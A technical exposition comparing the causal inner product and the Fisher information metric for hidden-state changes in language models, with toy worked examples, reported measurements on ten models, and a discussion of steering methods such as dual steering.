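The causal inner product gives a change δ in the hidden state the squared length δᵀCδ, and the Fisher metric gives it δᵀF(h)δ. Both are the variance of the logit changes x_t = w_t·δ across the V tokens. C weights every token equally, by 1/V, while F(h) weights each token by its current probability p_t. The two squared lengths can differ more as the prediction gets further from uniform.

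### One set of vectors, two sets of weights

The pair formula for the variance holds for either set of weights:

δᵀF(h)δ = Σ_{t<s} p_t p_s (x_t − x_s)²

δᵀCδ = (1/V²) Σ_{t<s} (x_t − x_s)²

A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens has about 8.2 billion pairs, and in any given context nearly all of them include at least one implausible token. C weights all pairs equally, while F(h) gives almost all its weight to pairs of plausible tokens.

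Xu illustrates this with the text "She poured the milk into the", after which "cup" and "glass" might each have probability 0.5. A step that raises the logit of "cup" by ε, lowers that of "glass" by ε and leaves the others unchanged has squared length ε² under F(h) and 2ε²/V under C. A step that did the same to two very improbable tokens would have the same squared length under C, but a squared length close to zero under F(h).

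The ratio of the two squared lengths has simple limits. Let m be the plain average of the logit changes and p_max the largest probability. A variance is never more than the mean squared distance from any other point, so

δᵀF(h)δ ≤ Σ_t p_t (x_t − m)² ≤ p_max Σ_t (x_t − m)² = V p_max δᵀCδ

Exchanging the two sets of weights gives a lower limit in terms of the smallest probability, p_min:

V p_min ≤ δᵀF(h)δ / δᵀCδ ≤ V p_max

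When the prediction is uniform, both limits are 1 and the matrices are equal. The step between "cup" and "glass" reaches the upper limit, V/2, which is about 64,000 for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Both matrices transform correctly, so the ratio is the same in all coordinates, and we cannot use a change of coordinates to decide which matrix to prefer.

For the four-token model of tea, coffee, Monday and Friday, C = diag(0.5, 2, 1). The table compares C with the Fisher matrices in the two contexts.

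| Axis | C | F after "Would you like a cup of" | F/C | F after "The meeting is on" | F/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (tea against coffee) | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Second (Monday against Friday) | 2 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 3.92 | 1.96 |
| Third (drinks against days) | 1 | 0.0784 | 0.0784 | 0.0784 | 0.0784 |

The probabilities in both contexts are 0.49 and 0.01, so the limits on the ratio are 1.96 and 0.04, and the first two axes reach them. Under C, a step along the second axis has four times the squared length of an equal step along the first. Under F(h) in the first context, the step along the first axis has about 12 times the squared length of the step along the second. In that context, two small steps of equal length under C, one along each axis, differ by a factor of 49 in KL divergence. Multiplying C by a constant can't correct this, because the ratio differs between axes.

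In the second context, F(h) ranks the three axes in the same order as C does. A researcher who compared the metrics only in contexts like this could conclude that they broadly agree.

### Splitting a token in two

A change to the vocabulary does make the metrics differ. Suppose a developer replaces "tea" with two tokens that each have its unembedding vector and half its probability. If the model has biases, the developer can do this by subtracting log 2 from the bias of each copy. The new model predicts the same drinks and days as before, except that it chooses between the two copies of "tea" with equal probability.

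The Fisher matrix does not change, because its sum now has two terms with weight p/2 in place of one with weight p, and the terms are otherwise identical. An uneven split would also leave it unchanged. C does change, because "tea" now appears twice among the five tokens. The diagonal of C goes from (0.5, 2, 1) to (0.56, 1.6, 0.96), and the first and third axes acquire a covariance of 0.16, so they are no longer perpendicular under C.

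In Chentsov's theorem, invariance under this kind of split singles out the Fisher–Rao metric. Someone who uses C to separate concepts may not care about this invariance, since the causal inner product was not meant to measure changes in prediction. But splitting can also break the assumption that Park and colleagues need for C, as the extra copies of "king" and "reine" did.

Real vocabularies contain many near-copies, such as the same word with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Their number depends on the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. Another case is padding rows, which in Xu's models hold an average probability below 3 × 10⁻⁷. They therefore barely affect F(h), yet each has the same weight in C as a common word.

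### The high-temperature limit

C does describe changes of prediction at a very high softmax temperature. At temperature T, the step δ changes the logits by x_t/T, so the quadratic approximation to the KL divergence is half the variance of x_t/T. Multiplying by T² gives

T² · KL ≈ ½ Var_{p_T}(x)

where p_T is the prediction at temperature T. The range of the logit changes is R/T, and the relative error of the approximation is at most about a third of that range, so it disappears as T grows. The prediction p_T meanwhile becomes uniform. Together these give

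T² · KL → ½ δᵀCδ

for a step of any size, not only a small one. In the first context of the four-token model, the diagonal of the Fisher matrix times T² moves towards C as follows.

| Temperature | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 0.726 | 1.097 | 0.796 |
| 8 | 0.619 | 1.523 | 0.943 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

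The first two axes swap places at a temperature of about 2.8. Xu derives the same limit and connects it with distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's predictions. At high temperature, matching the predictions becomes the same as matching the logits, apart from a constant added to all of them.

In a model without biases, C is also the Fisher matrix at h = 0, where every logit is zero and the prediction is uniform. No text produces that state in a model with RMSNorm, because RMSNorm keeps the length of the normalized state close to √d. C is therefore the exact local metric at a point far from the states the model uses.

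### Averages over many contexts

C might still describe the effect of a step on average, even if it is wrong in each context. To see when it does, let p̄ be the average of the predictions over a collection of contexts, and let E stand for the average over them. In every context, Σ_t p_t w_t w_tᵀ = F(h) + w̄w̄ᵀ. Averaging both sides and subtracting the outer product of the overall mean gives

Cov_{p̄}(w) = E[F(h)] + Cov(w̄)

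The left side is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the average prediction. One part of it comes from the uncertainty that remains within a context, and the other from how the mean unembedding vector varies between contexts.

If the two contexts of the four-token model are equally common, each token has an average probability of 0.25 and the left side equals C. The average Fisher matrix is diag(0.5, 2, 0.0784). It matches C on the first two axes, where the large errors in the two contexts cancel. On the third axis, the mean vector is 0.96 in one context and −0.96 in the other, a variance of 0.9216, and

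0.0784 + 0.9216 = 1

Nearly all the variance along the axis between drinks and days comes from differences between contexts. Within each context, the model gives nearly all the probability to one of the two groups, so a small step along this axis barely changes the prediction. The fixed metric C overstates the average effect of such a step by a factor of 12.8, even though the average prediction is exactly uniform.

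### Why token frequencies matter

In real text, the average prediction is far from uniform. If a model has output biases and training reaches a minimum of the loss, the average probability of each token t equals its frequency in the training text. This is because the derivative of the average loss with respect to b_t is the difference between that probability and that frequency, and the derivative is zero at a minimum. Models without biases have to match the frequencies through h and W, and may do so less exactly.

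Word frequencies are extremely uneven. In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) give frequencies of about 0.059 for "the" and 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ for "isotropy" in large English corpora, a ratio of 1.7 million. When they drew words uniformly from a vocabulary, they got mostly rare ones, such as "scintillation", "rubato" and "bridgnorth", whereas drawing from running text gave "the" and "of" several times.

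Earlier studies that Yokoi and colleagues cite found that the vectors of common and rare words occupy different regions. The frequency-weighted mean therefore lies near the common words, and the covariance around it differs from C. Uneven frequencies would make little difference if common and rare words had similar distributions of vectors.

Suppose we change the frequencies in the four-token model so that nine contexts in ten are about drinks. The covariance under the average prediction becomes diag(0.884, 0.464, 0.410), and the average Fisher matrix becomes diag(0.884, 0.464, 0.0784). C stays at diag(0.5, 2, 1), so it ranks the first two axes in the wrong order even compared with the average Fisher matrix.

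Yokoi and colleagues tested how the weights matter in practice by whitening word embeddings, averaging them into sentence vectors and scoring these on a sentence-similarity benchmark. With GloVe embeddings, whitening raised the score from 46.2 to 52.2 with uniform weights and to 66.9 with word-frequency weights. With Word2Vec, uniform weights lowered it from 57.0 to 56.0, while frequency weights raised it to 66.5. The choice between the two covariances can therefore matter a good deal, although these are older embeddings with one vector per word and the task differs from measuring changes in h.

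The frequency-weighted covariance is a possible compromise. Like C, it doesn't depend on context, but splitting a token leaves it unchanged. If the prediction at some state h₀ equals the token frequencies, this covariance is also the Fisher matrix at h₀. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* uses this covariance to approximate the KL divergence from a word's context distribution to the overall word frequencies, and extends the argument to the final layer of language models.

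The paper tested the approximation on word vectors trained on 17 million words of text. The regression slope, which the theory predicts to be 1, was 0.909 when h₀ was estimated from the vectors of "the", "of" and "and", and 1.384 when h₀ was the average of all word vectors. The divergences ranged from 0.04 nats for "the" to 11.3 for the most specific word, and many distributions are therefore far from the one at h₀. For a small step from one of these distant distributions, the frequency-weighted covariance can be as wrong as C. Even on average, it overstates the effect by Cov(w̄), which was also the difference between C and the average Fisher matrix on the third axis.

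### Xu's measurements on ten models

How much the metrics disagree in trained models is an empirical question, and the November 2026 version of Xu's preprint has the most direct evidence. It measures each change of the state by its logit distance,

D = Σ_t (x_t − m)² = V δᵀCδ

which is the squared length under the causal inner product times the size of the vocabulary. It compares D with the exact KL divergence and with ½δᵀF(h)δ.

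Xu tested seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and two Qwen3 base models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model read 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens and predicted the next token. Xu used 512 documents to compute an average state and the other 1,024 to measure the effects.

The changes follow the singular directions of the unembedding matrix after its average row is subtracted. These directions are the eigenvectors of C, and the squared singular values are its eigenvalues times V. Xu sorted the directions from largest to smallest singular value and divided them into twenty bands of equal size. For each document, Xu replaced the state's component in one band with the average state's component in that band. As controls, Xu did the same in eight random subspaces with as many dimensions as the band, and rescaled each control change to the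 Euclidean length of the band's change.

C is not a good guide to the effect on the prediction. It predicts the least effect for changes in the bottom band. These changes did move the logits less than the controls in every model, but their KL divergence was several times larger (3.5 and 4.1 times that of the controls in the two Qwen models). They also raised the loss on the actual next token several times as much as the controls did.

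| Effect of a change in the bottom band | Range across the ten models |
|---|---|
| Logit distance, relative to controls of equal length | 0.09 to 0.29 |
| Rise in the loss | 0.17 to 1.23 nats |
| Documents where the effect per unit of logit distance exceeds the controls | 83 to 93% |
| Documents where the KL divergence exceeds the controls | 47 to 68% |
| Documents where the most probable token changes | 25 to 48% (controls: 10 to 29%) |

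The third and fourth rows differ because the change in the bottom band moves the logits much less to begin with. An unusually large effect per unit of logit distance doesn't always make up for that, so in a typical document the total effect is similar to that of a control. The median excess in loss over the controls was between −0.13 and 0.02 nats. The tenth of documents with the largest excess accounted for 63 to 115 per cent of the total. (A share above 100 per cent means that the excess in the other documents was negative overall.)

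The disagreement is also confined to a small part of the spectrum. For each band, Xu computed the average of ½δᵀF(h)δ per unit of logit distance and divided it by the same quantity for random subspaces. This ratio was between about 0.5 and 2 for most bands. It rose steeply over the last few and was highest in the bottom band in every model, reaching 12 to 38 in one comparison.

A value of 1 means that F(h) and C are proportional on average, but they may not be equal. Dividing by the value for random subspaces removes any overall difference in scale, and opposite errors in different documents can cancel in the average, as they did on the first two axes of the four-token model.

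C was a better guide at the top of the spectrum. In nine of the ten models, removing the top band raised the loss by 0.96 to 1.75 nats, at least as much as removing the bottom band did. This increase came from a large logit distance, since the increase per unit of distance was only 0.4 to 2.4 times that for the random subspaces. The exception was Llama, where removing the top band raised the loss by 0.60 nats and removing the bottom band raised it by 0.79.

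The bands, Euclidean length and the choice of random subspaces all depend on the coordinates. In coordinates where C is the identity, all singular values are equal and there is no bottom band. The result therefore concerns the model's own coordinates, with the gains of the last normalization folded into the unembedding matrix. Xu repeated the comparison without folding them in. The pattern remained in nine models but not in Pythia-70M, where the KL divergence for the bottom band was 0.71 times that of the controls.

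A version without this dependence would use the directions where the ratio of the average Fisher matrix to C is largest or smallest, which Xu identifies as the generalized eigenvectors of the two matrices. The singular directions are a convenient substitute because they can be computed from the weights alone.

### The role of the two leading tokens

The pair formula suggests an explanation. A direction has a small singular value when the vocabulary as a whole varies little along it, but the few plausible tokens may still differ along it. For example, the first axis of the four-token model has the smallest eigenvalue of C, but when the next word is a drink, the plausible tokens are tea and coffee, which differ only along that axis.

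To test this, Xu took the unembedding vectors w₁ and w₂ of the two most probable tokens in each document and calculated what share of the squared length of w₁ − w₂ lies in each band. A random direction would have five per cent in each. For two tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the expected share in the bottom band is below five per cent, because the band's squared singular values average only 0.31 to 0.41 of the overall mean. For the two most probable tokens, the bottom band's share was several times five per cent. Across the twenty bands, the logarithm of the ratio between the most probable pair's share and a uniform pair's share had correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 with the logarithm of the effect per unit of logit distance.

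Leading tokens tend to be common ones, so Xu also drew pairs in proportion to the tokens' average probabilities. The share of these frequency-weighted pairs in the bottom band was 7.2 to 10.8 times that of uniform pairs. The leading pair's share was 1.29 to 1.59 times that of the frequency-weighted pairs. Most of the difference from C therefore comes from which tokens are common overall, and a smaller part comes from the particular context. A fixed metric based on a frequency-weighted covariance might remove much of the average disagreement. Xu did not test this, and the comparison concerns where the differences lie, not the size of the KL divergence.

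The frequencies also help explain why the effect remains after averaging over 1,024 documents. The decomposition of the average covariance shows that a band can have an unusually high average effect if common tokens differ along it more than rare ones do, or if the mean vector w̄ varies relatively little along it between contexts. The frequency-weighted pairs support the first explanation but do not rule out a contribution from the second.

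The changes in probability also occurred where the explanation predicts. The change in the leading pair's combined probability accounted for 44 to 64 per cent of the bottom band's excess KL divergence over the controls, movement of probability within the pair for 27 to 51 per cent, and movement among all other tokens for 1 to 15 per cent. These three parts add up exactly to the KL divergence. Loss followed the same pattern. When Xu sorted the documents into ten groups by the leading pair's share in the bottom band, the excess loss stayed near or below zero until a group's average share passed five per cent.

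Another experiment replaced the bottom-band part of one document's state with that of a second document, whose most probable token was the first document's runner-up. In nine models, this moved the leading pair's odds towards those in the second document. The median replacement closed 15 to 54 per cent more of the gap in log-odds than random replacements of the same length. In Qwen3-8B it closed 13 per cent more, but the interval included zero. The movement was no larger than the leading pair's share in the band would predict, so the experiment adds little evidence beyond the geometry already measured.

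Xu suggests that training may produce this arrangement. In simplified models, the weights that rule out implausible tokens keep growing during training, while those that set the odds among plausible tokens stay finite. Large singular values would then correspond to ruling out implausible tokens, and small ones to setting the odds among plausible tokens. The data fit the claim about small singular values, since changes in the bottom band moved probability within the leading pair more than changes in the top band did, relative to controls. The data did not establish that the top band rules out implausible tokens.

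### Flatter and sharper predictions

If the metrics disagree because the prediction is concentrated on a few tokens, they should disagree less when the prediction is flatter. Xu varied the softmax temperature for the same documents and changes. At T = 0.5, the bottom band's KL divergence was 3.6 to 10.4 times that of the controls. At T = 8, it was 0.09 to 0.30 times that of the controls, almost the same as the ratio of the logit distances (0.09 to 0.29).

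The Fisher metric is mathematically guaranteed to agree with C at a high enough temperature, so the convergence alone does not test the explanation. The experiment shows roughly how high the temperature must be. The ratio was still above 1 at moderate temperatures, and by T = 8 the Fisher metric gave nearly the same comparison as C.

The same pattern appears across documents at the ordinary temperature, without any change to the model. In the Pythia models, the excess loss was 0.23 to 2.02 nats for the third of documents with the most concentrated predictions, 0.14 to 1.08 nats for the middle third, and 0.01 to 0.33 nats for the third with the flattest. C is thus least reliable when the model's predictions are concentrated on a few tokens.

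### Other texts, other controls and exceptions

Xu repeated the measurements at earlier positions in the web documents, on program code and with two instruction-tuned models, which gave 56 further combinations of model, text and position. The effect per unit of logit distance was highest in the bottom band in all 56, and the result at equal length held in 55. The exception was Qwen3-8B at the eighth token of code, where neither the KL divergence nor the loss was reliably above the controls. The leading pair's share in the bottom band was only five per cent there, so the explanation predicts a weak effect.

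The Qwen models also have a few coordinates with gains close to zero, which create two or three directions in the bottom band that hardly affect the logits. These directions accounted for 43 per cent of the squared length of the change in Qwen3-8B and 38 per cent in Qwen3-1.7B. Leaving them out raised the ratio of KL divergences from 3.5 to 7.7 in Qwen3-8B and from 4.1 to 8.5 in Qwen3-1.7B.

The finding about logit distance depends on matching the lengths. In eight models, the squared length of the state's component in the bottom band was 2.8 to 5.6 times that of its component in a random subspace. When Xu left the controls at their natural length, the logit distance in Llama was 1.19 times that of the controls instead of a small fraction of it. The KL divergence was still 3.3 to 21 times that of the controls across the ten models. The KL result also held after the 16 most extreme coordinates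 of the state were removed, but the logit distance in Qwen3-8B was then no longer clearly below that of the controls.

Earlier studies reported that removing the smallest singular directions has little effect on the ranking of the top tokens or on task accuracy. Xu repeated the removal used in one of them, a hallucination detection method called HARP, on Llama-3.1-8B. The original top token stayed first in 47 per cent of documents, compared with 68 per cent after random removals of equal length, and the KL divergence was 4.3 times as large as after the random removals. HARP used different prompts and scoring, so the two results may not conflict. The KL divergence also includes changes in the top token's probability, which can be considerable even when the token stays first.

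The evidence comes from one researcher, who tested models with at most eight billion parameters on texts of up to 128 tokens. The researcher chose many of the comparisons before knowing the outcomes and recomputed the results with separate code, which makes selective reporting and simple programming errors less likely.

### Truncating the unembedding matrix

Compression needs one fixed ranking of directions for all contexts, which seems to favour C. The usual method keeps the directions with the largest singular values. Xu removed 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the directions, replaced the lost part of the state by its average, and compared four ways of choosing them:

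| Method | Metric | How it uses the states |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value | C | Not at all |
| Fisher ranking of the singular directions | F(h) in each document | Size of the state's component along each direction |
| Whitened | C | Covariance of the states |
| Fisher-whitened | Average F(h) | Covariance of the states |

Truncation by singular value did worst. With 20 per cent of the directions removed, it raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than random truncation, although it usually moved the logits less. Ranking the same singular directions by the expected effect of removing them, as measured by the Fisher information, raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than random truncation. The two methods chose directions that overlapped by at most 27 per cent.

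This improvement may not be due to the Fisher matrix. At 20 per cent, the whitened method, which does not use the matrix, raised the loss less than the Fisher ranking in nine of the ten models. The whitened method minimizes the average squared error in the logits on actual states, counting every token equally. It also had more freedom, because it could remove any subspace and not only a set of singular directions.

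Comparing the whitened and Fisher-whitened methods is a fairer test, since both account for the states' covariance and differ only in that the first uses C and the second uses the average Fisher matrix. The Fisher-whitened method did better in 1 of 9 comparisons in Llama and the two Qwen models, for Qwen3-1.7B with five per cent removed, and in 9 of 21 in the Pythia models.

The effect of removing a direction depends on both the metric and how much the states vary along that direction. Truncation by singular value ignores this variance, although the bottom band held 1.5 to 6.6 times its share of it in the last layers before the final state. The average Fisher matrix has two other problems. Averaging F(h) removes its dependence on the context, which is its main advantage, and the quadratic form can be inaccurate for a change as large as removing a fifth of the directions. Either problem could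 explain why the average Fisher matrix did not help more, but Xu's experiments do not distinguish between them.

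## Choosing a metric to turn a probe into a change of the hidden state

A probe β scores how strongly a concept is present at h by the dot product β·h. Researchers often want to change h so that this score rises by ρ, and any change δ with β·δ = ρ does this. If h has 4,096 coordinates, that condition leaves 4,095 degrees of freedom, so infinitely many changes give the same score. Given a metric M, researchers can choose the change with the smallest squared length, δᵀMδ.

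### The cheapest change for a given rise in score

Suppose the cost of a change is ½δᵀMδ. At the cheapest change with β·δ = ρ, the gradient of the cost, Mδ, must be parallel to β. Otherwise a small move that keeps the score fixed would lower the cost. So Mδ = νβ for some number ν, and δ = νM⁻¹β. The condition on the score gives ν = ρ/(βᵀM⁻¹β), and therefore

δ = ρM⁻¹β / (βᵀM⁻¹β)

at a cost of ρ²/(2βᵀM⁻¹β). Dario Picozzi's *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* proves that any other change with the same rise in score costs more, by half its squared distance from δ under M. Multiplying M by a constant doesn't affect δ, so only the relative lengths of different directions matter.

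*FishBack* proves that a pseudoinverse can replace the inverse when M is singular, provided that no change of length zero raises the score. Otherwise, the problem has a useless solution. In the "yes" and "no" model, for example, adding to the second coordinate of h raises the score of any probe with a positive second entry but does not change the prediction.

Three metrics are in common use:

- M = I gives a multiple of β itself. This is the usual practice of adding the probe to the hidden state, which Park and colleagues call Euclidean steering.
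- M = C gives a multiple of C⁻¹β, the step that the causal inner product prescribes in every context.
- M = F(h) gives a multiple of F(h)⁻¹β, which has the lowest KL divergence to second order and changes with the context.

### Three steps for one probe

In the four-token model's first context, "Would you like a cup of", tea and coffee each have probability 0.49, and Monday and Friday each have probability 0.01. In this context, F = diag(0.98, 0.08, 0.0784) and C = diag(0.5, 2, 1). The probe β = (1, 1, 0) gives a higher score to states that make tea more likely than coffee or Monday more likely than Friday. The table shows the change each metric gives for ρ = 1, its KL divergence, and the new probabilities of tea and Monday.

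| Metric | Step | ½δᵀFδ | Exact KL | Tea | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.133 | 0.127 | 0.711 | 0.024 |
| C | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.315 | 0.287 | 0.819 | 0.011 |
| F(h) | (0.075, 0.925, 0) | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.504 | 0.061 |

For other values of ρ, the steps scale with ρ and the quadratic penalties with ρ². Under C, the penalty is smaller along the first axis because the vocabulary as a whole varies less along it. Under F, it is smaller along the second axis because the tokens that differ along that axis are improbable in this context.

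After "The meeting is on", the step for F becomes (0.995, 0.005, 0), which changes the next-token distribution by 0.010ρ². The steps for I and C stay the same, but they now change the distribution by 0.49ρ² and 0.085ρ². The step for C therefore changes the distribution much less than the step for I (ordinary length) in this context, but more in the previous one.

The step for M = I depends on the coordinates because ordinary length does. If we double the second coordinate of h and halve the second coordinate of the unembedding vectors and the probe, M = I gives the same step as C.

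### A higher score with almost the same output

F has the lowest KL divergence in the table because it minimizes that quantity for a fixed rise in score. The low divergence is only an advantage if the score measures something worth changing. Here 92 per cent of the rise comes from the second axis, which mainly changes the odds of Monday against Friday. Those two tokens have a combined probability of 0.02, so the score rises by 1 while the probability of tea only rises from 0.49 to 0.504.

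A fairer comparison uses steps that equally raise the log-odds of the target tokens, tea and Monday, against their counterparts, coffee and Friday. A step along F⁻¹β that raises these log-odds by a small amount r changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of 0.75r² nats, about six times as much as the steps for I (0.127r²) and C (0.126r²).

The problem is the probe β, which weights both axes equally although only the first matters much to the output in this context. F correctly measures how much each step changes the output distribution. One remedy is to replace β with the gradient of the target log-odds at h. This gradient is the mean unembedding vector of the target tokens minus that of their counterparts, with each mean weighted by the current probabilities. Here it equals (1.96, 0.08, 0). Using F with this probe gives the step r(0.5, 0.25, 0), which raises the log-odds of tea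 against coffee and of Monday against Friday by r each. To second order, the resulting KL divergence is 0.125r², the lowest possible for a step that raises the target log-odds by r.

The remedy requires a list of target tokens, so it isn't available for a concept such as truthfulness. The gradient also changes with h, so anyone making a large change has to recompute it along the way.

### Dual steering

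Park and colleagues develop the choice M = F(h) into a method for changes of any size. Three of the four, Park, Choe and Veitch, had earlier proposed the causal inner product. They regard adding β to h as a type error, since the two are different kinds of vector, and add β to the mean unembedding vector w̄ instead. Dual steering moves h to a state h_t at which

w̄(h_t) = w̄(h₀) + tβ

where h₀ is the original state and t > 0. A small change δ of the hidden state changes w̄ by F(h)δ, so a small dual step solves F(h)δ = tβ. That is the least-cost formula with M = F(h). A longer path repeats the calculation at each new state.

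They prove that dual steering reaches a given score at the lowest exact KL divergence. The gradient of KL(p₀‖p_h) with respect to h is w̄(h) − w̄(h₀), where p₀ is the original prediction. At the state that minimizes this divergence among those with β·h = c, the gradient must be parallel to β, which gives the equation above. This part of the theorem requires no assumption about the concept.

The second part concerns what else changes. Suppose the context is "He is my" and the concept is male⇒female. An ideal intervention moves probability from "father" to "mother" and leaves "friend" alone. Park and colleagues pair up tokens that differ only in the concept, and define the off-target distribution by merging each pair into a single outcome and keeping the neutral tokens separate. They then prove that dual steering changes this distribution as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, under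 two assumptions:

- The score determines the probability of the concept through the logistic function, at every hidden state.
- Every pair divides its combined probability between its two tokens in the same proportion.

With equal proportions, the divergence splits into two parts:

KL(p₀‖p) = m₀ · KL(concept) + KL(off-target)

where m₀ is the total probability of the pairs before the change. If the score fixes the concept's probability, the first part is the same for every state with that score. Minimizing the whole divergence then minimizes the off-target part.

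The reversed divergence, KL(p‖p₀), can explain the side effects of Euclidean steering. Adding a fixed vector to h minimizes this divergence for a given dot product between that vector and w̄. The divergence weights the concept part by the probability of the pairs after the change, so a method that minimizes the total can reduce it by moving probability from the pairs to unrelated tokens.

Together, the two assumptions require the log-odds within each pair to be the same for all states with the same score, so the difference between the two unembedding vectors must be parallel to β for every pair. The same condition defined an unembedding direction in the framework of the causal inner product, and trained models satisfy it only roughly. In the four-token model, the differences are (2, 0, 0) for tea and coffee and (0, 4, 0) for Monday and Friday, so no probe can satisfy the condition for both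 pairs.

Dual steering with β = (1, 1, 0), for example, holds the combined probability of the drinks at exactly 0.98, because the third coordinate of w̄ doesn't change. But the difference between the probabilities of Monday and Friday can't exceed 0.02, which limits t to 0.04. The probability of tea therefore never rises above 0.51, however high the score goes. Raising the score by 1 changes the distribution by 0.026 nats, and raising it by 5 changes it by only 0.19.

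### When the Fisher matrix is nearly singular

There is always a limit on t, because the mean w̄ is a weighted average of unembedding vectors and can't leave their convex hull, while w̄(h₀) + tβ eventually does. When a few tokens have almost all the probability, w̄ starts close to the hull's boundary. If only "father" and "uncle" are plausible, for example, F(h) has almost no variance in the direction from "father" to "mother". Solving F(h)δ = tβ for male⇒female then gives a very large step or fails numerically. Park and colleagues report that this happens often.

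Their algorithm uses damping to avoid the problem. At each step it

1. computes F at the current state,
2. solves (F + αI)v = β for v,
3. moves h by a fixed Euclidean length in the direction of v.

They set α to 0.005 and solve the equation with 20 iterations of the conjugate gradient method, keeping only the 20,000 most probable tokens. Dropping the other tokens changed F by less than 0.0001 in the case they checked, which is small compared with α.

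Damping also makes the algorithm take nearly the same step as Euclidean steering where the eigenvalues of F are much smaller than α, because v is then close to β/α. At the near-certain state h = (5, 0, 1.946) of the four-token model, the damped step for ρ = 1 is (0.53, 0.47, −0.05), compared with (0.5, 0.5, 0) for Euclidean steering. The theorem doesn't cover these steps. Park and colleagues argue that they move the prediction towards greater uncertainty, after which F has enough variance along β for later steps to follow dual steering. In their measurements, which fit this account, the cosine similarity between β and the actual change in w̄ rose over the early steps, then fell as the path approached another part of the boundary. It stayed lower throughout for Euclidean steering.

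### Experiments on Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2

Park and colleagues compared dual and Euclidean steering on two models. For Gemma-3-4B, a language model, the concepts were three changes of verb form (such as "build" to "builds") and English⇒French, with more than 300 token pairs. They drew contexts from 10,000 web texts and kept those in which the three most probable tokens were all on the same side of the concept and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. In MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images, the caption's vector takes the place of h and the image vectors take the place of the unembedding vectors. The concepts for this model included yellow⇒green for generated pictures of coloured shapes and carrot⇒broccoli for photographs.

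They tested two probes for each concept. One was the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups of contexts, and the other was the same difference for w̄. Both separated held-out contexts well. They then steered held-out contexts from the base side of the concept until its probability reached 0.9999, and compared the methods at equal concept probability along the way. This avoids the problem of comparing steps at equal probe score. They used three measures of side effects:

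| Measure | Ideal result |
|---|---|
| Total probability of the token pairs | Stays constant |
| KL divergence of the off-target distribution from the original | Zero |
| Change in the inverse ranks of off-target outcomes, weighted by their original probabilities | Zero |

Dual steering did better on all three measures in the main comparisons, which used the w̄ probe for English⇒French, yellow⇒green and carrot⇒broccoli. Park and colleagues present these results as curves and do not give a typical size for the improvement. In one Gemma example, the context ended in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the aim was to turn verbs such as "maintain" into the third person. Euclidean steering gave "to" substantial probability partway through, whereas dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains". In a MetaCLIP-2 example, Park and colleagues steered "a photo of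 one cat" towards dogs. With Euclidean steering, the top result was temporarily a picture of a cat and a dog together.

Euclidean steering sometimes did as well on the off-target KL divergence, mostly with the probe made from average hidden states. Park and colleagues explain that it works when the pairs hold nearly all the probability at the start and the probe favours them over neutral tokens, so that little probability moves to other tokens. Even then, the order of the off-target outcomes could change considerably. A simpler reason may also be that a difference between hidden states is already a change of h, so adding it to h involves no conversion and no type error.

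The experiments also show a gap between probe score and output in a real model. States on the dual steering paths usually had a lower concept probability than natural contexts with the same score, and Park and colleagues conclude that their assumption about the probe does not strictly hold. Dual steering still had fewer side effects at equal concept probability, but the choice of contexts limits how far this result generalizes. The pairs held at least 0.7 of the probability at the start, so steering was less likely to go through improbable tokens than it would be in a context where the concept hardly matters.

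### Do fixed log-odds protect the output?

Park and colleagues also object to judging the causal inner product by logit differences, which they did in their earlier tests with "king", "queen" and "King". Two tokens' probabilities can change even when their logit difference stays constant, because the softmax also depends on all the other logits. In the first context of the four-token model, a step of −3 along the third axis leaves the logit difference between tea and coffee at zero but lowers the probability of each from 0.49 to 0.054.

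One argument for C is that keeping a logit difference fixed also fixes a conditional probability. If the log-odds of "King" against "king" stay the same, so does the probability of the capital letter given that the next token is one of the two. This is what separating two concepts means in that framework, and it holds in every context and for steps of any size. F(h) doesn't guarantee this, since a step chosen with it may greatly change the odds between two improbable tokens if doing so adds little to the step's length under F(h). C also doesn't require a starting prediction or recalculation along the path.

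The reply is sound for separating concepts but doesn't cover leakage, the movement of probability from the pairs to neutral tokens. The causal inner product doesn't limit leakage, so anyone who wants the rest of the output to stay the same has to measure it. The experiments on Gemma and MetaCLIP-2 compared dual steering only with adding the probe, so they don't show whether dual steering has fewer side effects than a step along C⁻¹β.

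### One change for many contexts

Dual steering computes a separate path for each context. Many applications instead add one fixed δ in all contexts, and then the relevant cost is an average. To second order, the average KL divergence over a set of reference contexts is

½δᵀE[F(h)]δ

where E is the average over those contexts. The best metric for a reusable change is therefore M = E[F(h)], the averaged Fisher matrix.

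It is better to average the Fisher matrices over contexts and then find the best step than to find the best step in each context and average the steps. If the two contexts of the four-token model are equally common, E[F(h)] = diag(0.5, 2, 0.0784), and the best step for β = (1, 1, 0) is ρ(0.8, 0.2, 0), with an average KL divergence of 0.2ρ² to second order. Averaging the two contexts' best steps instead gives ρ(0.535, 0.465, 0), which raises the divergence to 0.288ρ². Each context's best step changes the logits of tokens that are improbable in that context but probable in the other, and only the averaged matrix accounts for the effect in both.

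C selects the same step as E[F(h)] here, because the two matrices agree on the first two axes. They separate when the contexts are unequal. If nine contexts in ten are about drinks, the best step becomes ρ(0.344, 0.656, 0):

| Metric | Average cost |
|---|---|
| E[F(h)] | 0.152ρ² |
| I | 0.169ρ² |
| C | 0.292ρ² |

A step with a low average penalty can still have a high penalty in a rare context. In the one context in ten about days, the step given by the averaged matrix has a quadratic penalty of 0.84ρ², ten times that of the step given by C. If such contexts matter, they need more weight in the reference set.

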